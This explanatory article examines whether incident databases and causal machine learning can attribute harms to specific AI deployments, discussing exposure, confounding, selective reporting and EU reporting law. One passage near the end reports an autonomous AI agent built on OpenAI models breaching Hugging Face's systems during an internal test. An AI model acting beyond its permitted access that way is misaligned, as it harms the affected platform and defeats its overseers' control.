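# Confounding and selective reporting in AI incident records: can causal machine learning attribute harms to particular deployments?

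## What do AI incident records contain, and what is a causal claim about a deployment?

AI incident databases are public collections of reports about events in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone, or nearly did. Editors, volunteers and automated news filters build them, mostly from press coverage, and researchers and policymakers read them to learn how AI fails in practice. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a system, a court setting damages or an insurer pricing a policy would also want the databases to show how much of the harm would not have happened without the system.

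Economists have long studied questions of that kind in settings where they couldn't run experiments. Causal machine learning is a recent family of their methods. A prominent example, double machine learning, uses prediction algorithms to remove the influence of measured characteristics, such as a patient's age or illness, before estimating the effect of a policy or product. Whether such a method can work on incident records depends first on what the records contain.

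### The main collections

Contributors to the AI Incident Database (AIID) submit news articles, court filings and social media posts, and editors manually group those about the same event under a numbered entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors a working definition of an incident that covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID, after 5,866 submissions.

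The entries cover a broad range of subjects. Of the 148 that editors added between May and July 2026, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 25 political influence operations, and 18 robots, vehicles and other physical machines, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). Each entry adds one to the total, but entries differ enormously in size. One recent entry in the AI Incident Database covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while another covers a single hospital patient who was ultimately unharmed.

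The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and far more automated collection. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news-tracking service supplies clusters of articles about the same event. Language models then sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, and another model writes the title, summary and data fields from three of the articles. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor. By November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards combined. A typical entry gives the country, the industry, the kind of people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task.

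In this collection, the label "incident" does not mean that AI was found to have caused harm. The clearest example is the OECD's *AI System Halves Sepsis Deaths at Florida Hospital* (2026). Tampa General Hospital installed Palantir software to detect early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and according to the summary, the software saved nearly 900 lives over four years. The classifier still labelled this an incident, with the machine-written explanation that sepsis deaths are a realised harm and the AI system addressed them.

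An entry from four days later is more typical. The Seattle Fire Department had run the Corti AI system on all its emergency medical calls since December 2023, and routed some callers to a nurse line instead of sending an ambulance. The summary in the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) links this to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. That may well be right, but the entry gives neither the number of calls the system handled nor the response times from before December 2023, so a reader has no baseline for measuring the delay.

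The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker that uses a language model to assign standard codes to AIID reports, covering 1,600 incidents, for the type of risk, the cause and the severity of the harm. The initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates severity in 13 categories, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic.

Such codes make the entries easier to sort, but they are still judgements about what a news report meant. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models did at least as well against the experts' eventual consensus, which is more reassuring about the models than about the severity ratings. An analyst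 who uses severity as the outcome in a statistical model is therefore working with a noisy measure.

One group of MIT's codes, called the "causal taxonomy", records whether the reports present a human or an AI system as the main cause, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it came before or after deployment. Despite the name, assigning these codes does not involve comparing what happened with what would have happened without the system. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tags about half of all incidents as intentional, and for many of these the comparison would be hard even to describe, because a scammer without one voice-cloning program could use another.

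### One entry, field by field

Incident 1374 in the AIID comes from a hospital, and it shows what an analyst has to work with. A nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described a sepsis alert, purportedly from an AI system, that set off an urgent protocol for an older patient with a dialysis catheter. The protocol included intravenous fluids. The nurse objected that fluids could dangerously overload this patient, and a physician stepped in and ordered a different treatment. These are the other main fields of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026):

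| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Incident date | 17 February 2026, the day the magazine article appeared; the event took place "a few years" earlier |
| Deployer | St. Rose Dominican Hospital |
| Developer | Unknown |
| Implicated system | Unknown sepsis alert technology |
| Harmed or nearly harmed | The hospital, patients, nurses, doctors and "epistemic integrity" |
| Number of reports | 1, from *Scientific American* |
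| Machine-assigned codes | Lack of capability or robustness; main cause AI; unintentional; after deployment |

This is a useful description of how an alert can push staff towards a bad decision, but it lacks nearly all the information needed to estimate an effect.

The largest gap is exposure, which Mengesha and colleagues define as the opportunity for harm to occur. Here it would be the number of patients the alert monitored. The entry is consistent with one near miss among 200 patients or one among 200,000, which call for very different responses from the hospital. It also omits the patients who came through unharmed, including any whose sepsis the staff caught early because the alert fired. It doesn't record how often staff at St. Rose, working without an alert, started fluids for dialysis patients who should not have had them.

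The entry names no product or version, and because the true date is also missing, nobody could work out from the entry which version was running. Naming a product doesn't fully solve this problem, since Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that a system can change substantially while keeping its brand name. They also warn that incident counts need a defensible exposure denominator before anyone presents them as comparative safety rates.

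Better forms would close some of these gaps. The draft report form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has a required field for the model version and includes questions about how the deployer had configured the system, including how much autonomy it had. With those answers, an analyst could group incidents from the same deployment, meaning one AI system that one organisation uses in a given place and period. But people fill in incident forms only after a harm or near harm, so the records would still leave out the times the system was used and nothing went wrong.

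The data needed to estimate an effect often exist, but they tend to be held by different institutions from those that keep the public incident records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, points out that public databases hold mostly high-level information, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. A hospital's electronic records, for example, would normally show who arrived, when, how ill they were and what happened next.

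Much research can do without the second kind of data. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, used AIID reports to identify six mechanisms by which AI deployments lead to harm. A detailed account of a single case is useful for that purpose, but it is inadequate for estimating how much harm a deployment causes.

### From a monitoring question to a causal one

Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone who monitors AI harms should first write down a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event counts, and over what period. For an emergency department, the question might be how many patients triaged with an AI tool leave with a missed diagnosis each year.

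That question has an answer even if the tool is harmless, because emergency departments miss diagnoses without any AI. To make the question causal, we have to compare the tool with an alternative, for example by asking how many of the same patients would have left with a missed diagnosis if nurses had triaged them the old way. The answer depends on the alternative. The same tool could look harmful compared with experienced nurses and beneficial compared with a rival product or no triage at all, and all of these findings could be true together.

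An invented hospital data set illustrates the remaining terms. It covers 200,000 emergency visits, half for severe conditions and half for mild ones. Staff can consult an AI triage tool, and they use it more often when a patient looks very ill, in 70,000 of the severe visits and 30,000 of the mild ones. Clinicians miss the diagnosis in 2% of severe visits and 0.5% of mild visits without the tool, and in 2.4% and 0.6% with it. Suppose also that severity is the only thing that influences both the decision to use the tool and the chance of a miss. No real hospital could observe what the last column of the table shows.

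| Group | Visits | Missed diagnoses | Missed diagnoses had nobody used the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, with tool | 70,000 | 1,680 | 1,400 |
| Mild, with tool | 30,000 | 180 | 150 |
| Severe, without tool | 30,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Mild, without tool | 70,000 | 350 | 350 |

Each visit has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if staff use the tool and Y(0) if they do not. Each equals 1 for a missed diagnosis and 0 for a correct one. The idea of potential outcomes dates back to Jerzy Neyman in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin extended it to non-experimental data in the 1970s. The effect of the tool on a visit is Y(1) − Y(0). Staff triage each patient either with the tool or without it, so only one of the two values can be observed. For a patient triaged with the tool, the missing value is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the deployment.

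Averages over many visits are more tractable, and a common way to express them is the relative risk, the probability of harm with the deployment divided by the probability without it:

relative risk = P(Y(1) = 1) / P(Y(0) = 1)

The relative risk is 2.4% / 2% = 1.2 for severe patients and 0.6% / 0.5% = 1.2 for mild patients. If staff used the tool on all 200,000 visits, they would miss 3,000 diagnoses, and if they never used it, they would miss 2,500, so the true relative risk in the whole hospital is also 1.2. A method should recover that number here before anyone trusts it on harder data. The ratio doesn't show how the harm is split between the two groups. Of the 310 additional misses in the table, 280 happen to severe patients, because their risk was higher to begin with.

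Severity is a confounder in this example, meaning that it affects both where staff use the tool and how much harm occurs there. An analyst cannot directly compare patients with the tool to patients without it, because the first group is mostly severe and the second mostly mild. The analyst can compare patients with and without the tool at the same level of severity. Severity then serves as a covariate, a measured characteristic for which the analysis adjusts.

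That remedy needs a record of severity. If the hospital never recorded it, the analyst could not separate the tool's effect from the patients' condition any better with two million visits than with 200,000. The extra visits would only make the estimate of the two combined more precise. Econometricians call this an identification problem, meaning that the data and assumptions would not determine the causal effect even with unlimited observations. For incident records, it is a more serious problem than sample size. An incident database might contain some of the 1,860 misses that occurred with the tool, but it would contain none of the 98,140 visits in which staff used the tool and made the right diagnosis. It would also omit the 950 misses without the tool, because they implicate no AI system.

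### Harm in a population and harm to one person

From the full table, we know that patients triaged with the tool had 1,860 missed diagnoses and would have had 1,550 without it. The answer to the regulator's question is therefore that the deployment accounts for exactly 310 missed diagnoses, or one in six. The relative risk alone gives the same fraction, (1.2 − 1) / 1.2. An insurer could set a premium using this fraction, and a regulator could weigh the 310 missed diagnoses against whatever waiting time the tool saves.

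A patient who sues the hospital, by contrast, wants to know whether the tool caused their own diagnosis to be missed. The table does not show which of the 1,860 patients had a diagnosis missed because of the tool. It also does not show how many did, because 310 is a net figure. The tool might have caused 400 misses and prevented 90 others. Using a population effect to prove what happened to one patient requires further assumptions or evidence about that patient's case, such as a log showing that the tool ranked the patient as low priority and that the nurse followed the ranking.

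Incident records bear more on the patient's question than the regulator's. For each event, AIID editors use the available reports to judge whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. Double machine learning and related methods address the regulator's question, and they need data on whole groups of people, with and without the deployment. An analyst who applies these methods to incident records is trying to estimate an effect across a group from several thousand individual judgements, none of which measured that effect. Journalists, editors or language models made most of those judgements.

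## Why can raw incident counts not show how harmful a deployment is?

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about AI risks, reports that incident databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That doesn't show that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous, because ChatGPT alone had around 850 million weekly users in December 2025, and even a very safe product used that widely would have produced many incidents. Atherton and McGregor give further reasons to distrust company totals in the AIID: a firm with many products collects more entries, and a company's count can rise without any new event when editors merge two duplicate names.

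The expected number of incident records is a product of three quantities:

expected records = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of real harms that end up in the database. In the hospital example, staff used the triage tool on 100,000 visits and missed the diagnosis in 1.86% of them. If 1% of those misses reached a database, the database would hold about 19 records. If it held 38 a year later, the hospital might have used the tool on twice as many patients, the tool might have become twice as dangerous, or journalists might have reported twice the share of misses. Exposure and harm per unit of exposure are hard to separate even when the reporting rate is constant.

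### Dividing by exposure

Road vehicles are the easiest case because exposure has a natural unit, the mile. Mengesha and colleagues found that crash reports to the US road-safety regulator involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period, so reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash figures come from mandatory filings, but the mileage is less reliable because the researchers estimated it from an industry association's totals and milestones announced by Waymo, the largest US operator.

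News-based counts can hide a change in the incident rate. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) with the miles that companies reported to California between December 2020 and November 2024. The monthly count was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. They conclude that growing deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents. The decline is uncertain, because a trend at least that steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were constant.

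Most AI systems have nothing like a car's odometer to record how much they are used, which is their exposure. Mengesha and colleagues rank the evidence for exposure in four tiers. The first is direct measurement from an authoritative source, the second is an estimate built from several partial sources, and the third is a range that experts consider plausible. In the fourth, the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100, so the analyst gives no estimate. An analyst can have no more confidence in the result than in the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

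The method then compares exposure and harm per unit of exposure across two periods. When exposure rises, the trajectory is "escalating" if harm per unit also rises and "mitigating" if it falls. When exposure falls, the trajectory is "concentrating" if harm per unit rises and "receding" if it falls. Three of the five worked cases, on cyberattacks, wrongful arrests and deepfake investment scams, were unclassifiable. This is a strength of the method, because a database search for each case had returned some incidents, and an analyst could easily have drawn a trend line from them.

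### The chatbot and self-harm estimate

The main case concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 included a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it.

Incident databases gave little idea of the scale of harm. A language model found two matching AIID incidents in 2024, with one harm each, and 12 in 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two entries about broad patterns rather than single events, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI. In the OECD's monitor, after duplicates and general stories were removed, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

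They therefore built an estimate from usage figures. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users and adjusted it for the share who live in the United States and for ChatGPT's share of traffic to AI platforms. This gave about 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied these numbers by 0.15%, which OpenAI reports as the share of weekly ChatGPT users whose conversations include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They then assumed that chatbots gave undesired responses in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

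| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | about 4 million | about 12 million | × 3 |
| Failing conversations (harm) | about 2.4 million | about 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Failing share (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

So the number of failing conversations rose by two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by almost half. (The paper prints the last ratio as 3/1.7, which is upside down, though the value beside it, 0.55, is about right.)

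The number of failing conversations in the table is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by an assumed failure rate, so the two trends were not measured separately. Dividing the first number by the second largely cancels out the number of users and leaves the assumed failure rate, averaged over the year. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's finding about its own models, applied to every other provider.

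OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it chose test conversations that were likely to elicit bad responses, and that those error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million failing conversations could therefore be far too high.

The direction of the trend has better support, because OpenAI also estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of responses that fall short of its guidelines by 65%. The size of the improvement is less certain. A drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who graded difficult conversations found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o, the older model behind the 60% figure.

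Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that the 0.15% figure, published in October 2025, applied to every month since January 2024, and that people talk to other chatbots about suicide as often as they do to ChatGPT, whose share of users fell to around 60% during the period. Other chatbots may well fail at different rates. In Anthropic's tests of its Claude chatbot, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in 56% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, and its successor, Opus 4.5, did so in 86%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are too different to show which chatbot is safer, but they give no reason to expect the same failure rate across the industry.

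Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. To calculate these weights, they allowed for an error of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, then drew all four numbers at random many times. The published weights imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the draws and rose in about 14%. The method divides the difference, 68%, between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to those two shares, so the 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation.

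The rule is cautious, but its inputs are rough judgements. The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent estimates, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would mostly cancel out because it affects both, but an error in OpenAI's failure rates would directly change the result.

### An index for the whole industry

Insurers would like an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) looks for one by comparing an incident index with a usage index for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. The incident index averages four series: AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic, covering actions such as account bans and reports of child exploitation. The usage index averages five series, including user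 numbers for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the volume of text that models process, and business spending, which counts double.

With 2023 set to 1, the incident index reached about 3.8 in 2025 and the usage index about 19.3. Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues then recalculated the ratio, leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and it fell clearly in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits, so its incident index relied only on company disclosures, which had hardly any data for 2023.

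These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one or two sources, but they don't show that the sources measure harm. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their incident index mixes actual harms with near misses, legal claims and misuse that a company stopped in time. Moderation figures rise when a company gets better at catching misuse, and lawsuits rise when lawyers find a promising legal theory. Growing attention to AI could inflate the AIID's count, while growing familiarity could deflate it. Trout and colleagues suspect that familiarity has a much larger effect, which would make AI look safer over time than it is. They also have only three annual data points, and their usage figures lean towards consumers even though the report is mainly about businesses.

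One comparison by Trout and colleagues deserves more weight than it gets, because both figures come from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only an eighth. Trout and colleagues attribute the small drop to better detection, which is plausible, but it could also mean that the industry-wide index exaggerates the improvement.

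Even a perfect index would pool thousands of deployments, so it could not show whether any particular one had become safer. The index could also improve without any improvement in the systems, because users learn where AI works reliably, as Trout and colleagues point out.

### Why a falling rate is not a causal effect

Mengesha and colleagues drew inspiration for their monitoring questions from the evidence-based medicine template of patient, intervention, comparison and outcome. Their version leaves out the comparison. That suits monitoring, which aims to notice whether a problem is growing, but answers to their questions therefore contain no counterfactual.

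Someone who confides suicidal thoughts to a chatbot might otherwise have called a helpline, spoken to a friend, searched the web or told nobody, so a failure rate of 33% is compatible with chatbots either preventing or causing deaths overall. The rate also counts bad responses, not injuries. Mengesha and colleagues do not claim to have estimated a causal effect, and they note that a full analysis would subtract any harm the systems prevent by replacing other causes of harm.

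The same applies to the hospital. If an update had reduced the share of missed diagnoses with the tool from 2.5% to the present 1.86%, the trend would be excellent, but the tool would still account for 310 missed diagnoses.

Other incident records are a poor comparison group for judging how harmful a deployment is. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 records about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. Among cases in which a generative AI system itself acted, real harm had occurred in 8% of records about assistants and 54% of records about fully autonomous systems. This difference does not show that autonomy causes more harm, because the two groups contain different kinds of record. Researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability disclosures almost never involve a real victim (5 of 285 in the whole registry), while attacks and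 failures in actual use usually do (179 of 202), and the mix of these changes sharply with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to infer an effect of autonomy.

A better comparison uses exposed people with and without the deployment. The difficulty is that they usually differ in other ways as well.

### Who uses the system, and where

The people who choose a particular product may already be at higher risk. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, is popular with teenagers, and Mengesha and colleagues note that most high-profile suicide cases involving chatbots concern teenagers. If such a platform had more incidents per user than ChatGPT, its design might be the cause, since persona chatbots tend to validate what users think. But its users might also have been more vulnerable whichever chatbot they chose. Dividing incident counts by the number of users can't distinguish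 these explanations.

Organisations also choose where to use a system, and they often put it where the need is greatest. Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because the patients who receive a treatment are the ones who seemed to need it. The hospital example has this problem because staff use the tool mostly on severely ill patients.

| Visits | Missed diagnoses with tool | Missed diagnoses without tool | Relative risk |
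|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,860 of 100,000 (1.86%) | 950 of 100,000 (0.95%) | 1.96 |
| Severe | 1,680 of 70,000 (2.4%) | 600 of 30,000 (2%) | 1.2 |
| Mild | 180 of 30,000 (0.6%) | 350 of 70,000 (0.5%) | 1.2 |

The crude relative risk in the top row ignores severity and makes the tool appear to nearly double the risk of a missed diagnosis. Adjusting for exposure makes no difference here, because both groups contain 100,000 visits. Comparing patients within each level of severity (stratification) recovers the true relative risk of 1.2.

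Patients triaged with the tool had 910 more missed diagnoses than the others, but 600 of these would have happened without it. Even without the tool, this group would have had 1,550 misses, against 950 in the healthier group. The crude relative risk of 1.96 combines this difference between the patients (1,550 / 950 = 1.63) with the effect of the tool (1.63 × 1.2 = 1.96). An insurer who relied on the crude figure would attribute 49% of the misses among the tool's patients to the tool, when the correct share is 17%.

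Confounding can also make a harmful system look safe. Suppose the hospital had been nervous about the tool and tried it mostly on mild cases, so that the tool group had 30,000 severe and 70,000 mild visits and the other group had 70,000 severe and 30,000 mild. With the same risks as before, there would be 1,140 missed diagnoses with the tool and 1,550 without it. The crude relative risk would be 0.74, and the hospital might conclude that the tool prevented about a quarter of missed diagnoses when it actually caused additional ones.

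Stratification works perfectly here because severity is the only confounder, the hospital recorded it, and it has just two levels. Real patients also differ in age, medical history, time of arrival and much else. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would split the visits into 1,024 groups averaging fewer than three missed diagnoses each, too few for reliable comparisons. Double machine learning is one way to adjust for many covariates without splitting the data into such small groups.

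### Other changes, and other versions

Organisations rarely change one thing at a time. Around the time that OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it also expanded access to crisis hotlines, rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. If self-harm among users fell afterwards, the new model might have caused all, some or none of the drop. This uncertainty matters more to a rival deciding which change to copy than to someone judging the whole package.

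In a hospital, the equivalent might be a cut in night staff in the same week that the triage tool arrives. An analyst who compared severely ill patients before and after that week would blame the tool for the effects of the staff shortage, no matter how carefully the hospital had recorded severity. To separate the two effects, the analyst would need patients triaged without the tool after the cut, or with it before the cut.

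A system can also change within weeks while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the default ChatGPT model of 15 August 2025 with its replacement of 3 October. The share of responses without prohibited content rose from 27% to 93% in tests involving signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and from 81% to 89% in tests on instructions for self-harm. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a typical user would have noticed a smaller difference. Still, a September incident and a November incident could both be recorded under the name GPT-5 even though they involved systems with quite different risks.

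An analyst who pools data from two versions of a system estimates an average that describes neither version and depends on how many conversations each one handled. Separating the versions creates a new problem if customers update at different times. If well-funded hospitals install a new version of a triage tool first, for instance, comparing the versions would also mean comparing rich hospitals with poor ones.

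## Which harms get reported, and how does that distort estimates?

No incident database comes close to containing every harm that occurred, and even if one did, exposure and confounding would complicate any comparison of deployments. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers who present safety rates for both an exposure denominator and "a clear account of coverage bias". The account of coverage bias is harder to supply, because an analyst can sometimes estimate exposure from a company's user numbers but has very little data on harms that nobody reported.

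### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone must detect the harm and recognise it as an AI failure. Someone must then make a record that survives, and the information must reach a person willing to report it. Finally, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

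The reporting rate for any kind of harm is the share that gets through all six filters, so moderate differences at each filter compound into large differences in reporting. If 80% of the harms that reach each filter get through it, about 26% end up in the database, compared with fewer than 2% if half get through each time.

Some missed diagnoses in the hospital example would never be discovered, because the patient recovered anyway or went to a different hospital. Gradual harms are even harder to detect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, a similar public collection. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in either.

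Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) have struggled to decide what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities began using the algorithm, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Editors could defend either a single entry for the whole scandal or a separate entry for every family, so an analyst who counts entries could get very different totals for the same harm.

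Even when people notice a harm, they may not know that AI was involved. A patient sent home from an emergency department would rarely learn that software had scored them as low priority. Li and colleagues suspect that students and employees conceal unauthorised use of generative AI, which would keep many failures out of the record. Deepfake impersonations, however, may be over-reported because they are sensational and easy to understand.

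Selective reporting could affect one of Li and colleagues' findings. Most of their 499 generative AI incidents harmed people who were not using the system, whereas an earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds found mostly harm to users. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to real differences between generative AI and older systems. That may be right, but heavy press interest in deepfakes, which mostly harm people other than the user, would also raise the share of recorded incidents that harm non-users.

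An incident report can also establish that AI was involved without identifying whose AI it was. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the agents involved were built on its models and had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Until then, an analyst relying on the public record could not have attributed the incident to a particular deployment.

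### Who discloses, and who is reading

The companies that know most about AI failures have a strong reason not to record them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) explains that a company's internal record of harms could become evidence against it, because a plaintiff must prove harm to win damages. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the result. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labeled "harms" or "incidents".

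This explanation is McGregor's judgement, but the AIID's experience is consistent with it. In 2023 editors began tagging public responses from the developers and deployers named in incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found such a response for only 5.8% of the incidents added since then. Companies might ignore the database for more mundane reasons than fear of a lawsuit, but whatever their reasons, the AIID depends mainly on journalists.

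The AIID also depends on a small group of readers. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 84% of its submissions, and that most of those who corresponded with the database submitted articles they happened to come across. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language news. They expect it to under-represent harms to marginalised groups and harms that occur inside private organisations or through ordinary administration. Nobody has measured these imbalances, because that would require counting the harms that never became news.

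The OECD's automated monitor has a wider reach, but it may count the same event more than once. The software processes news in a rolling four-day window, so it may record two articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart. News about a serious harm often continues for months or years, through investigations, lawsuits and anniversaries.

In the search for chatbot incidents involving suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues kept three individual cases for 2025 from the monitor's 77 matching entries. The window can't explain the whole drop, because some of those entries were never about a single event. Duplication also affects some harms more than others, since a death that leads to a lawsuit may reappear several times, while a death reported in a single local newspaper story appears only once.

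The choice of database can determine much of what a researcher sees. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, assembled 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's automated news monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These counts were taken after duplicates were removed, so they do not measure each database's full coverage, but the dataset still mostly reflects what the OECD's monitor picked up. Jiao and colleagues avoid causal claims and describe the links they find between types of failure and types of harm only as associations.

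### The AIID's but-for test

The last filter is the database's scope. AIID editors apply what lawyers call a but-for test, leaving out an event if "this specific harm" would probably have occurred in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The test is on the "Run the 60-Second Check" checklist in the October 2026 edition of Atherton and McGregor's guide.

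It is sensible for an archive to admit only incidents in which its editors judge that AI mattered. This keeps out stories in which AI is incidental, such as a company whose AI programme leaks employee data through ordinary weaknesses in access controls. However, it also removes cases that a causal analysis needs. An analyst who asked how often AI mattered among the entries would get an answer close to 100%, whatever the truth, because editors have already rejected the cases that might have shown otherwise.

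Suppose that journalists reported 186 of the 1,860 missed diagnoses with the hospital's triage tool, chosen without regard to whether the tool was to blame, and that these stories reached AIID editors. Since the tool accounts for one in six of the misses, about 31 of the 186 would not have happened without it. (The number would be somewhat higher if the tool had also prevented other misses.) Editors who applied a but-for test perfectly would admit those 31 and reject the other 155.

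Editors can't apply the test perfectly. They would read that software gave a sick patient a low score, but they wouldn't know what the nurse would have decided alone, and many of the 155 stories would read exactly like the 31. Editors could admit nearly all of them in good faith. Atherton and McGregor don't claim the test does more than this. They write that "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect, and that an incident title is not a finding of causation.

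The phrase "in substantially the same way" makes the test easier to meet than the causal standard in the hospital example. A criminal who clones a relative's voice to steal someone's savings could not have committed the crime in that form without AI, so the event belongs in the AIID. But if the criminal would otherwise have stolen the same money with a forged email, the event adds little or nothing to an estimate of how much more money victims lost because voice cloning exists.

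### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on journalists and volunteers. The broadest scheme is Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in employment, education and essential services. Companies that put such systems on the market must report serious incidents, including deaths, serious injuries and breaches of fundamental rights, to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred.

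The European Commission's *Article 73*, in the text as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to report an incident once it has established "a causal link" between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. These rules could produce much better evidence about individual cases than a news report.

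As in the AIID, someone has to judge causation before a report is made. Here that person works for the company that supplied the system, and so has far more information than an AIID editor and much more to lose. The Commission has tried to keep the threshold low. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the draft guidance treats an indirect link as sufficient, such as when an incorrect medical analysis causes harm only after a clinician acts on it.

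When a missed diagnosis follows a bad triage score and the triage tool is legally a medical device, any injury falls under the separate reporting rules for devices, because Article 73 then limits the duty to report to breaches of fundamental rights. Critics quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* also object that the draft assumes one system causes one incident, when interactions between several AI systems may cause some serious harms. That assumption would be a particular problem for anyone trying to divide the harm between deployments.

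It is unclear whether Article 73's reporting duty binds anyone yet. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems themselves, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

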